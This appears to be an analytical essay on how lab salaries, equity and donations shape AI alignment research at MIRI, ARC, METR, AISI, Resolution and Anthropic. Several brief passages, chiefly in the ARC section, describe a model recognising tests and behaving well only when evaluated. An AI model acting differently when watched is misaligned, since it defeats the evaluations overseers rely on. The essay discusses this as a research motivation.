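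Interpretability succeeded, but its aims changed. Early researchers hoped to reverse-engineer a network completely. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team had adopted a "more pragmatic vision" of working on tasks that researchers could test on today's models. Nanda was influenced partly by Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being tested.

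DeepMind pays far more than universities do, but Nanda's team there still moved away from the ambitious version of the agenda, so good pay evidently wasn't enough to preserve it. The pivot could still be an example of steering, since a company has more use for a tool that works on its current models than for a complete theory of neural networks. The team may have come to share that preference without any instruction from a manager.

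If the ambitious approach had stopped producing results, people outside the labs should have moved away from it too, and there is some sign that they did. In a discussion on LessWrong, one interpretability enthusiast complained that the whole field had made a mistake "in largely giving up" on it. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment theorist, doubted that any interpretability method could yet fully explain a set of tiny test networks, one of which has only 432 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while frontier models may have trillions. On that evidence, disappointing results explain the pivot at least as well as commercial pressure does.

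### Evaluations grew on lower pay

The recent history of dangerous-capability evaluations is more direct evidence against the idea that high lab pay deprives outside agendas of resources. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, and became independent at the end of 2023. ARC then appears to have helped fund METR. Grantable's *Alignment Research Center* shows that ARC made a single grant of $4.5 million in 2024, and Impala Digital's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC* lists ARC among METR's funders that year.

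METR took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which reproduces METR's tax filing. Everyone named in the filing earned less than $270,000, including pay from related organisations but excluding other benefits. That figure is close to the bottom of METR's current pay range for researchers.

METR established itself before it paid salaries close to the labs' base salaries, but competition with the labs made growth more expensive. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes told potential donors that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree, especially given the "skyrocketing comp" at AI companies. METR has kept growing despite a later shortage of suitable candidates. Its website names 25 technical staff, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes hiring researchers from top PhD programmes and giving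 permanent jobs to some of its contractors. Hiring people early in their careers, or people who already know the organisation, may be easier than outbidding a lab for its established staff.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grew even larger on lower pay. It has more than 100 technical staff, and most of its offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, according to a job advertisement on Jobs Radar. Not all of the staff are evaluators, because AISI's work extends well beyond dangerous capabilities, but few independent groups of any kind have that many technical staff.

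AISI has also attracted senior people from better-paid jobs. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become a research director. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving argued that coordination was important and under-resourced. A government institute can offer researchers influence over policy that a lab can't, and some people will accept a large pay cut for that.

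Public money made this growth possible. Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, allotted AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and plans £60 million for each of the following four years. With inflation of 3 percent a year, £60 million in the last of those four years would buy what about £55 million buys in the first. If AISI also had to raise salaries faster than inflation to keep its staff, it would have to employ fewer people or spend less on computing power. Pay may therefore harm evaluations more from now on than it has so far.

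Outside evaluators also still depend on the labs for access to unreleased models, which higher salaries wouldn't change.

### The end of Superalignment

Scalable oversight developed mostly inside the labs. Irving worked on debate and led teams at both OpenAI and DeepMind. In 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, which aimed to work out within four years how to align AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike.

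OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. According to MIRI's June newsletter, Leike said the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. That is one former employee's estimate, and it covers more than the Superalignment team.

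A pay gap can't easily explain these departures, because OpenAI was one of the best-paying employers in the world. Leike went to Anthropic, which also pays well, to continue the same kind of research. If the team lacked computing power, a nonprofit could hardly have provided it. Scalable oversight therefore lost a team at OpenAI, but some of its leading people continued the work at Anthropic.

MIRI's newsletter mentions an earlier exodus from OpenAI in 2020, after people became concerned about the lab's commitment to alignment. Several of those who left later founded Anthropic.

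OpenAI still studies alignment, but the work of one current team sounds closer to the product than a four-year plan for superintelligence does. The job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes research on training models to understand what users are asking for, act on it faithfully and report their own limitations honestly. The team publishes results and puts promising techniques into the models OpenAI deploys. Job advertisements are a limited guide to what teams do, though, and the one for OpenAI's general alignment role still includes finding ways for people to supervise models.

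OpenAI later closed another team, called mission alignment. Its seven members promoted the company's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone, so their work wasn't a technical research agenda. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company transferred them to other teams and made their leader its "chief futurist". A company can end a line of work this way without anyone resigning.

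### A nonprofit with $160 million

Some work on scalable oversight has since moved out of the labs. Irving left AISI in 2026 to start a nonprofit, Resolution, in the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Reflections on AISI*, he gave family reasons for leaving. Resolution combines researchers from AISI's alignment team with Timaeus and aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It plans to work on several kinds of theory together, so that each can fill gaps in the others. For example, a proof that honest answers win a debate is of little use if ordinary training never produces models that play the winning strategy. Learning theory might show when training would produce such models.

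Its founders considered joining a lab, which would have given them easier access to models. They gave two reasons for staying independent. If they find only evidence that alignment is difficult, they want to be free to raise the alarm. They also believe that lab safety research "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. They argue that even if a lab promised a recruit freedom to try something else, urgent work on current systems would be hard to resist.

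Resolution's founding statement is the most direct claim by senior researchers that moving to a lab changes what people study. But Resolution was trying to recruit when it published the statement. It also attributes the pressure more to urgency than to salary, and expects to feel that pressure too.

The founders' choices show that some senior people will give up a lot for independence. Daniel Murfet, for instance, left a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, however, Resolution promises to pay well above the usual level at nonprofits and universities, though it says it won't match lab equity. The grant is $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on successful hiring and the need for computing power. Coefficient Giving confirmed it only six weeks after the first conversation.

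A single funder can therefore change an agenda's prospects faster than salaries are likely to, but it can also leave other groups short of researchers. Resolution took people from AISI, and it acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as other groups. It doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring. If it succeeds, theoretical work on oversight will have a strong new organization behind it, but smaller groups may have fewer people who can train new researchers.

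### ARC's theoretical bet

At the beginning of 2022, ARC had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu, and hoped to hire one or two more. It later advertised theory jobs that would pay most people $150,000 to $400,000. The top of that range overlaps with lab base salaries. In January 2024 ARC paused hiring for its theory team, and Christiano left that year to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

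ARC's revenue also fell, from $10.0 million in 2023 to $5.2 million in 2024. METR was part of ARC for most of 2023, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that donors had lost interest in theory. ARC spent about $4.5 million in 2024, not counting the $4.5 million grant.

Its researchers want to predict how a neural network will behave by analysing its workings, without relying on a sample of its answers. Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one in a million situations. A thousand random tests would have a 0.1 percent chance of catching it, and a 95 percent chance would take about three million tests. A model that could recognise tests might behave well in all of them.

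ARC's method starts from a description of the inputs and calculates how each layer of the network transforms them. Its researchers have an algorithm that estimates the average output of one simple kind of network with random weights, and does so more efficiently than sampling. They hope to extend this to trained networks, then train models to reduce the estimated chance of catastrophe.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by a researcher at ARC, acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find the structure that training adds to a network. ARC has also given little recent thought to what behaviour it should reward. But its theory has recently produced more concrete problems, and it can hand some of these to academics who already specialise in the relevant maths. A group that can divide its agenda this way doesn't have to hire every researcher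 away from a university or a lab.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In a post titled *Returning to ARC*, he estimated a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He gave ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He estimated that its work over the next few years might cut the overall risk from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent, which he considered an exceptional opportunity.

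MIRI's leaders and Christiano both think that powerful AI could arrive soon, but they drew opposite conclusions about theory. MIRI's leaders didn't expect theory to produce enough in time. Christiano thinks people will be too busy and confused during a crisis to invent a new approach, so some of them should start now. They differ mostly in how promising they think the particular research is, and ARC could end up like MIRI's team if its results disappoint. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

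Nothing in this history suggests that lab pay caused ARC's pause. A lab would presumably pay ARC's founder a great deal, but he went to work for the government and then returned to a nonprofit. He is an unusual case, though, and ARC may have lost less famous candidates to labs without anyone recording it.

### Public money for theory

Britain has tested whether money can draw more people into neglected alignment research. The government launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* quotes the government calling alignment one of the most urgent technical challenges of the time and arguing that solving it would remove a major barrier to AI adoption. AISI runs the programme, and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners' contributions raised the total to £27 million.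 OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of that. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners, so companies whose salaries may draw people out of theory are helping to fund it.

More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The organisers shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

The winners include LawZero's plan for a "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere will study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems, and what they should remember or forget. Two Stanford researchers will test a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

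The programme received more than 13 applications for every grant, so it had no shortage of people willing to work on alignment at roughly university pay. Some applicants probably relabelled work they already wanted to do, and many may not have been good enough. But the organisers funded only 59 percent of a shortlist they had already screened for feasibility and the team's ability. If some of the 41 shortlisted proposals they didn't fund were good, more money would have supported more research without higher salaries.

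Grants like these especially suit professors. Someone with a permanent post at Yale can spend part of the year on alignment without a lab-sized salary, and can bring in students. The same grant is less attractive to a junior researcher who would need another job when it ended. The first awards show that public money can start projects, but whether it can sustain an agenda depends on later rounds and on who stays in the field between them.

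### Which explanations fit?

The table rates how well each explanation fits what happened. "Strong" means the people responsible gave this reason, or budgets clearly support it. "Some" means a participant's account or partial figures support it. "Weak" means it fits but has little direct evidence. "Against" means events contradict it, such as an agenda growing despite low pay. People seldom announce that they moved for money, so "none found" under pay is much weaker evidence than "against".

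| What happened | Pay gap | Research results | Time left | Funders' or managers' decisions | Computing power and model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations lost its home at MIRI | None found | Strong | Strong | Some, after the team left | None found |
| DeepMind's interpretability team became more pragmatic | Against | Some | Weak | Weak | None found |
| Evaluations grew at METR and AISI | Against, though it raised METR's costs | None found | None found | Strong | Some |
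| OpenAI's Superalignment team ended | Against | None found | None found | Some | Some |
| Oversight theory gained a home at Resolution | Weak | Weak | Some | Strong | Against |
| ARC's theory team paused hiring, then revived | None found | Some | Some | Weak | None found |

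## How does company stock influence research inside and outside the labs?

Labs pay alignment researchers partly in shares or options, so research that persuades a lab to delay or cancel a model could cost the researchers money. Employees will also donate some of their stock wealth to independent groups, which could make them important funders of work outside their companies. Nobody has measured how much this incentive or these donations affect alignment agendas. The evidence consists of arguments about incentives, employees' accounts of their own motives, and huge pledges, most of which charities have yet to receive.

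### The case for paying risk evaluators in cash

In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, Adam Scholl argues that AI companies are neglecting a basic precaution:

1. Nearly all their staff receive much of their pay in equity, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release.
2. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models.
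3. The people whose job is to sound the alarm therefore risk losing huge sums if they do.
4. Paying them in cash would avoid this conflict of interest.

The labs' job advertisements confirm that safety staff receive equity. But caution may not always lower the share price, because a serious accident would lower it too. Suppose an evaluator holds $4 million in shares, and delaying a model would cut the price by 10 percent. Releasing it carries a 5 percent chance of an accident that would cut the price by 60 percent, an expected loss of 3 percent. The delay would cost the evaluator $400,000, and the release would cost $120,000 on average. The shares give the evaluator some reason to worry about accidents, but on these invented numbers the evaluator would still be $280,000 better off on average if the model were released. The value of the shares also does not reflect harm to anyone other than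 stockholders.

The conflict of interest is greatest for people whose decisions can move the share price, such as executives and those who sign off on releases. A junior interpretability researcher's next paper probably won't affect the price. But stock could influence which research gets done. A researcher might have to choose between working on a training method that would make the next model easier to sell and a test that might show the company shouldn't build it. If enough people with shares prefer the training method, work on the test could decline without anyone suppressing a result.

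Anthropic has applied similar reasoning to its own governance. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's board, and Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the people who run the trust as "financially disinterested trustees". Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* explains that companies often pay directors in stock, which helps align their incentives with stockholders' interests. Stock would presumably have the same effect on safety staff.

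### Why Joe Carlsmith accepted equity

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risk of AI seizing power, gave an unusually full account of how he decided to accept equity. In late 2025 he left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after nearly seven years and joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character and constitution.

Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he put the chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future at 10 percent or more, and thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, and that his background suited this particular job. Before he joined, he and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only to publish writing about his work there.

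One objection he took seriously was that Anthropic already employed too much of the field's talent. That could encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company, and leave the field exposed if Anthropic went wrong. He accepted that he was making this concentration worse.

Scholl asked in the comments why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity in a company whose models he might need to judge unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. Choosing safety over sales would cost equity holders money, and a decision as big as dropping out of the AI race could cost them a great deal. He said equity might bias someone's view of the risk, or give them a selfish reason to favour the company even if they saw the risk clearly.

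He weighed this against how much he could donate, security, the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, and the ability to help his family and perhaps raise children. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He provisionally decided to accept the equity, keep discussing the question, and give it up later if his role or his views changed. He also planned to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to leave or absorb a fall in the share price.

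Carlsmith's reasons suggest that equity can matter even to someone who didn't choose a job for the money. Everything on his list is reasonable to want, so the conflict can persist among thoughtful people.

#### Can people tell whether equity affects them?

Another Anthropic employee said in the discussion that equity had little effect on their decisions, and that they hardly ever thought about the value of their shares when arguing inside the company for something commercially costly. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about the money is weak evidence that it has no effect.

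The employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to be convinced, and listed other pressures that seemed much stronger. These included colleagues' views, a secure and prestigious job, the fear of hurting people's feelings, and the appeal of having inside knowledge. Another commenter agreed that having all one's friends believe something probably distorts judgement more than shares do. Unlike the employee, though, this commenter thought people should refuse the equity and also have a plan for resisting the social pressure.

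The commenters also disagreed about whether owning shares makes a warning more or less believable. Inside a company, someone who says "this will hurt my equity too" may persuade colleagues who stand to lose money. Outsiders often suspect that talk of extinction is meant to advertise the product's power, so they may put more trust in someone who owns no shares.

### Would cash remove the bias?

Paying researchers in cash instead of stock would remove only part of the pressure to please their employer. Suppose a lab pays an evaluator $1 million a year in cash, and the best alternative is a nonprofit job at $400,000. Being fired would cost the evaluator $600,000 a year, so they would still have a strong reason not to annoy the lab. They would also care just as much about their colleagues' opinions.

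An evaluator who holds company stock loses money if their warning lowers the share price, even if every manager welcomes the warning. Their salary, by contrast, is at risk only if a manager retaliates or the company has to cut jobs. Paying evaluators in cash instead of stock would remove the automatic loss, and a contract guaranteeing two years' pay after dismissal would reduce the fear of retaliation.

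The cost to a large lab would be small. Giving 100 evaluators $600,000 each a year in cash instead of stock would cost $60 million, about 0.4 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The evaluators might still see it as a pay cut if they expected the shares to rise sharply. They could also spend the cash on other AI stocks, as Carlsmith had done, so the policy would need to limit what they could own.

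Carlsmith pointed out that much of the effect of Scholl's proposal depends on whether the cash makes up for the lost equity. If safety staff simply gave up their shares, the proposal would create a new pay gap inside the labs, in which they would earn far less than colleagues who make models more powerful. Researchers who care about both safety and money would then have a reason to choose capabilities work.

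A lab could test how much equity matters by comparing researchers who joined at different times. Researchers hired for similar jobs shortly before and after a jump in the company's valuation may hold very different amounts of stock, even though their colleagues and salaries are similar. The lab could show them all the same disguised safety reports, some about its own models and some about a rival's, and ask how serious the risks were. If those with more stock were more lenient only towards their own company, equity would be a likely cause.

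Selling their stock can also make researchers more independent. Someone with $10 million in cash from selling shares can afford to resign or fund their own research. If unsold shares have been keeping alignment researchers at Anthropic, departures should rise after spring 2027, when the limits on selling end for many of them.

### How shares become grants

Anthropic encourages staff to donate their equity by matching donations with its own shares. According to an employee who helps colleagues plan their donations, the company gives three shares for every one that relatively early employees donate, on up to half of their equity. It matches later employees' donations one for one, on up to a quarter of their equity.

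An early employee with $20 million of equity could therefore pledge $10 million, and the company would add $30 million, so charities would get $40 million. A later employee with $4 million could pledge $1 million, and the company would add $1 million, so charities would get $2 million.

Because of the match, pledging shares doesn't necessarily remove a conflict of interest. If the share price halved before anyone sold the donated stock, the early employee in this example would lose $5 million and the charities would lose $20 million. An employee who cares about those charities therefore has a larger stake in the share price than one who keeps all their shares.

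Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half of Anthropic's staff take part. She cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which would bring in roughly $53 billion from the company. That is $2.30 for every dollar pledged, so if the estimate is right, about two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the three-to-one match. People who joined early will have by far the most influence over where the money goes.

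TechCrunch's figures are based on a share price of about $95. The table converts them to $83, the listing price at which Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November 2026.

| Source of donations | Value at $83 a share | When charities might receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable |
| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
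| Company match on those pledges | $46 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Co-founders' pledges | $112 billion | Up to a year before they can sell all their shares |

The co-founders' pledges are the largest and least certain. All seven have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, but Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Even if they keep the promise, they would have $28 billion left between them at the listing price, an average of $4 billion each, so the pledges don't free them from the conflict Scholl describes.

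The Public Benefit Fund already holds its shares, but Anthropic owns the fund and might not use it for alignment at all. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because that work has commercial as well as public value. The fund is for other ways of pursuing its mission, such as large donations to nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic's example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts, though by the same reasoning agent foundations would be a natural candidate, since it has public value and little commercial use.

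In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg describes these donations as a cost to shareholders, which Anthropic recorded as a non-cash expense. Anthropic pays its match in non-voting shares, so a charity that holds them depends on Anthropic's success but has no say in how the company is run.

#### What has been paid

Far less money has reached charities than the pledges suggest, and none of the Anthropic funding described here is for alignment research. Anthropic has promised $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits, and the first $500,000 went to recipients including a food bank, a homeless shelter and a firefighters' toy programme. It has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to a fellowship that places people in nonprofits to help them use AI. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI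 safeguards.

Employees' own gifts are harder to trace. The employee who described the match wrote that colleagues had already done some substantial things, most of them confidential. Many people who could sell shares before the listing apparently used the money to exercise more options, because under the tax rules this could greatly increase what they gave later. That plan works well if the share price rises, but it delays the donations and makes more of them depend on one company.

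Donations can also stall before they reach their final recipients. Many donors use donor-advised funds, accounts that let them give shares to charity now and choose the recipients later. Canelakes notes that these funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money could stay there for years.

### What the money could do for independent groups

If donors spent 1 percent of the employee pledges and company match on alignment each year, that would be about $660 million at the listing price. It could pay 660 independent researchers $1 million each, which is on a par with the labs, though some of the money would have to go to computing power and other costs.

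Nobody knows whether alignment will get that much. Pollard reports that global health and animal welfare charities are also preparing for donations from AI wealth. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion in July, partly because it expected far more money for such work.

Higher pay also can't immediately increase the number of experienced researchers. METR already struggles to fill well-paid jobs, and if ten similar groups could all offer $1 million, they would at first compete for many of the same people. Higher pay should help more over several years, because more junior researchers could afford to stay in independent work long enough to become mentors.

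Theoretical research could benefit from much smaller sums. An early Anthropic employee could fund a $200,000 salary for an agent foundations researcher for a year by donating $50,000 in shares, with the company's match providing the rest. A single enthusiastic donor could fund a small agenda for decades.

Individual donors could also support work that the main funder avoids. In early 2025 Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that over half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation whose grants Coefficient Giving directs. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including work by organisations linked to the rationalist community, such as MIRI. Coefficient Giving wants more independent donors. It has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to them do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal spending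 on AI safety.

#### Too few people to give it away

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. They direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he expects the total to pass $1 billion soon. At $1 billion, each grantmaker would direct an average of $17 million to $33 million.

A grantmaker with $20 million to spend could make one large grant to an established evaluations group or 100 grants of $200,000 to individual theorists. The large grant takes far less checking. A shortage of grantmakers could therefore favour big, familiar agendas even if every donor wanted to help neglected ones.

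80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that, for this reason, much of the new money could take years to spend. The guide also discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and the writer's former employer, a sign of how few institutions dominate the field. Hiring seems to help. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in a year while its grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million, and its own staff say the quality of the grants held up.

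### What happens if the shares fall?

Chen also asked how exposed safety funding would be to a crash in the labs' value. Donations from lab employees are clearly exposed, as is money from the OpenAI Foundation, whose stake of about a quarter of OpenAI was worth around $220 billion in spring 2026. Chen suspects that older donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied up in AI. A group that replaced one of these donors with another could therefore be just as exposed.

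Suppose a group gets $6 million of its $10 million budget from people whose wealth is in lab stock. If the stock falls by 80 percent and these donors cut their giving in proportion, the group's income drops to $5.2 million. If only $2 million came from such donors, it would drop to $8.4 million. Lab pay would fall too, so researchers would be easier to recruit, but the group couldn't afford them.

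One person replying to Chen wondered whether this might be fine, because safety funding would be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled. That depends on the cause of the crash. If progress slowed everywhere, researchers would have more time and could manage with less money. But Chen also mentions the possibility that the government shuts down Anthropic in favour of a rival's model. Anthropic's donors would then lose their fortunes while the risk from AI stayed the same or grew.

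One participant in a discussion about the coming Anthropic money recalled the sudden arrival of grants from the FTX Future Fund, which relied on Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune. People left their jobs to start safety organisations, but the money disappeared within months, and more researchers had to compete for what remained. Anthropic is a very different company, but charities could make the same mistake by hiring before donors have turned their stock into cash.

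Selling donated shares promptly would protect gifts a group has already received, and several years of reserves would give it time to adjust, but neither would protect future gifts. Early in 2026, an Anthropic employee advised people not to make irreversible career decisions that depended on a listing. The listing has now happened, but the same advice applies to decisions that depend on the share price.

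### Will lab employees pay for research that could hurt their company?

Critics of the new money expect it to favour research that doesn't interfere with the labs' business. One of them predicts that Anthropic's donors will assume that alignment is solvable, that studying it requires ever more capable models, and that technical research reduces the danger more than regulation or protest does. The donors would then put a lot of money into technical jobs in or alongside AI companies and give little to people who want to stop the companies.

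Another critic argues that this could happen without any donor intending it. Anthropic's staff share an employer, friends, advisers and a financial interest, so they may independently choose to fund similar work. Evaluations that fit the company's safety policy would seem more sensible to fund than a group arguing that Anthropic should halt development, and that group might soften its message to survive. A commenter added that the similarity begins with hiring, since people who think frontier companies shouldn't exist don't usually apply to them.

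There are good replies to this concern. Donors normally fund what they believe in, and a shared belief in interpretability may be correct. Lab employees also disagree with one another. Carlsmith supports restraining AI development and thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and several Anthropic employees signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it. Groups that lab donors dislike can also seek money from governments and older foundations.

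The critics' case is stronger for policy work than for alignment research. A proof about how agents behave doesn't threaten the value of anyone's shares, so lab donors have no financial reason to avoid agent foundations, although they may think it unpromising. They have more reason to avoid evaluations that could stop a release. Even so, evaluators can be independent without refusing all AI wealth. Redwood depends on Coefficient Giving's money and still helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Stan reported in September that the next wave of such funding depended on two AI companies first listing their shares.

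Coefficient Giving's founders have tried to limit their own conflict of interest. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, Pollard reports. This removes the private gain, but the nonprofit still has more to give away if Anthropic does well.

The second critic made predictions that will be testable within about five years. If the critic is right, money from Anthropic equity should exceed 40 percent of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that have called for binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than average. The critic would admit being wrong if most of the money came from outside the industry and independent findings had led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

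The critic also predicted that METR would grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic. This is a poor test because METR refuses money from frontier labs and their employees, so it could fall behind even if those employees were impartial. A better test would compare groups that accept such money but differ in how critical they are, and check what each one asked for. If lab employees rejected critical groups much more often than donors without AI shares did, for projects of similar quality, that would be evidence of a funding effect. If employees became more willing to fund those groups after selling their stock, the shares would be the most likely reason.
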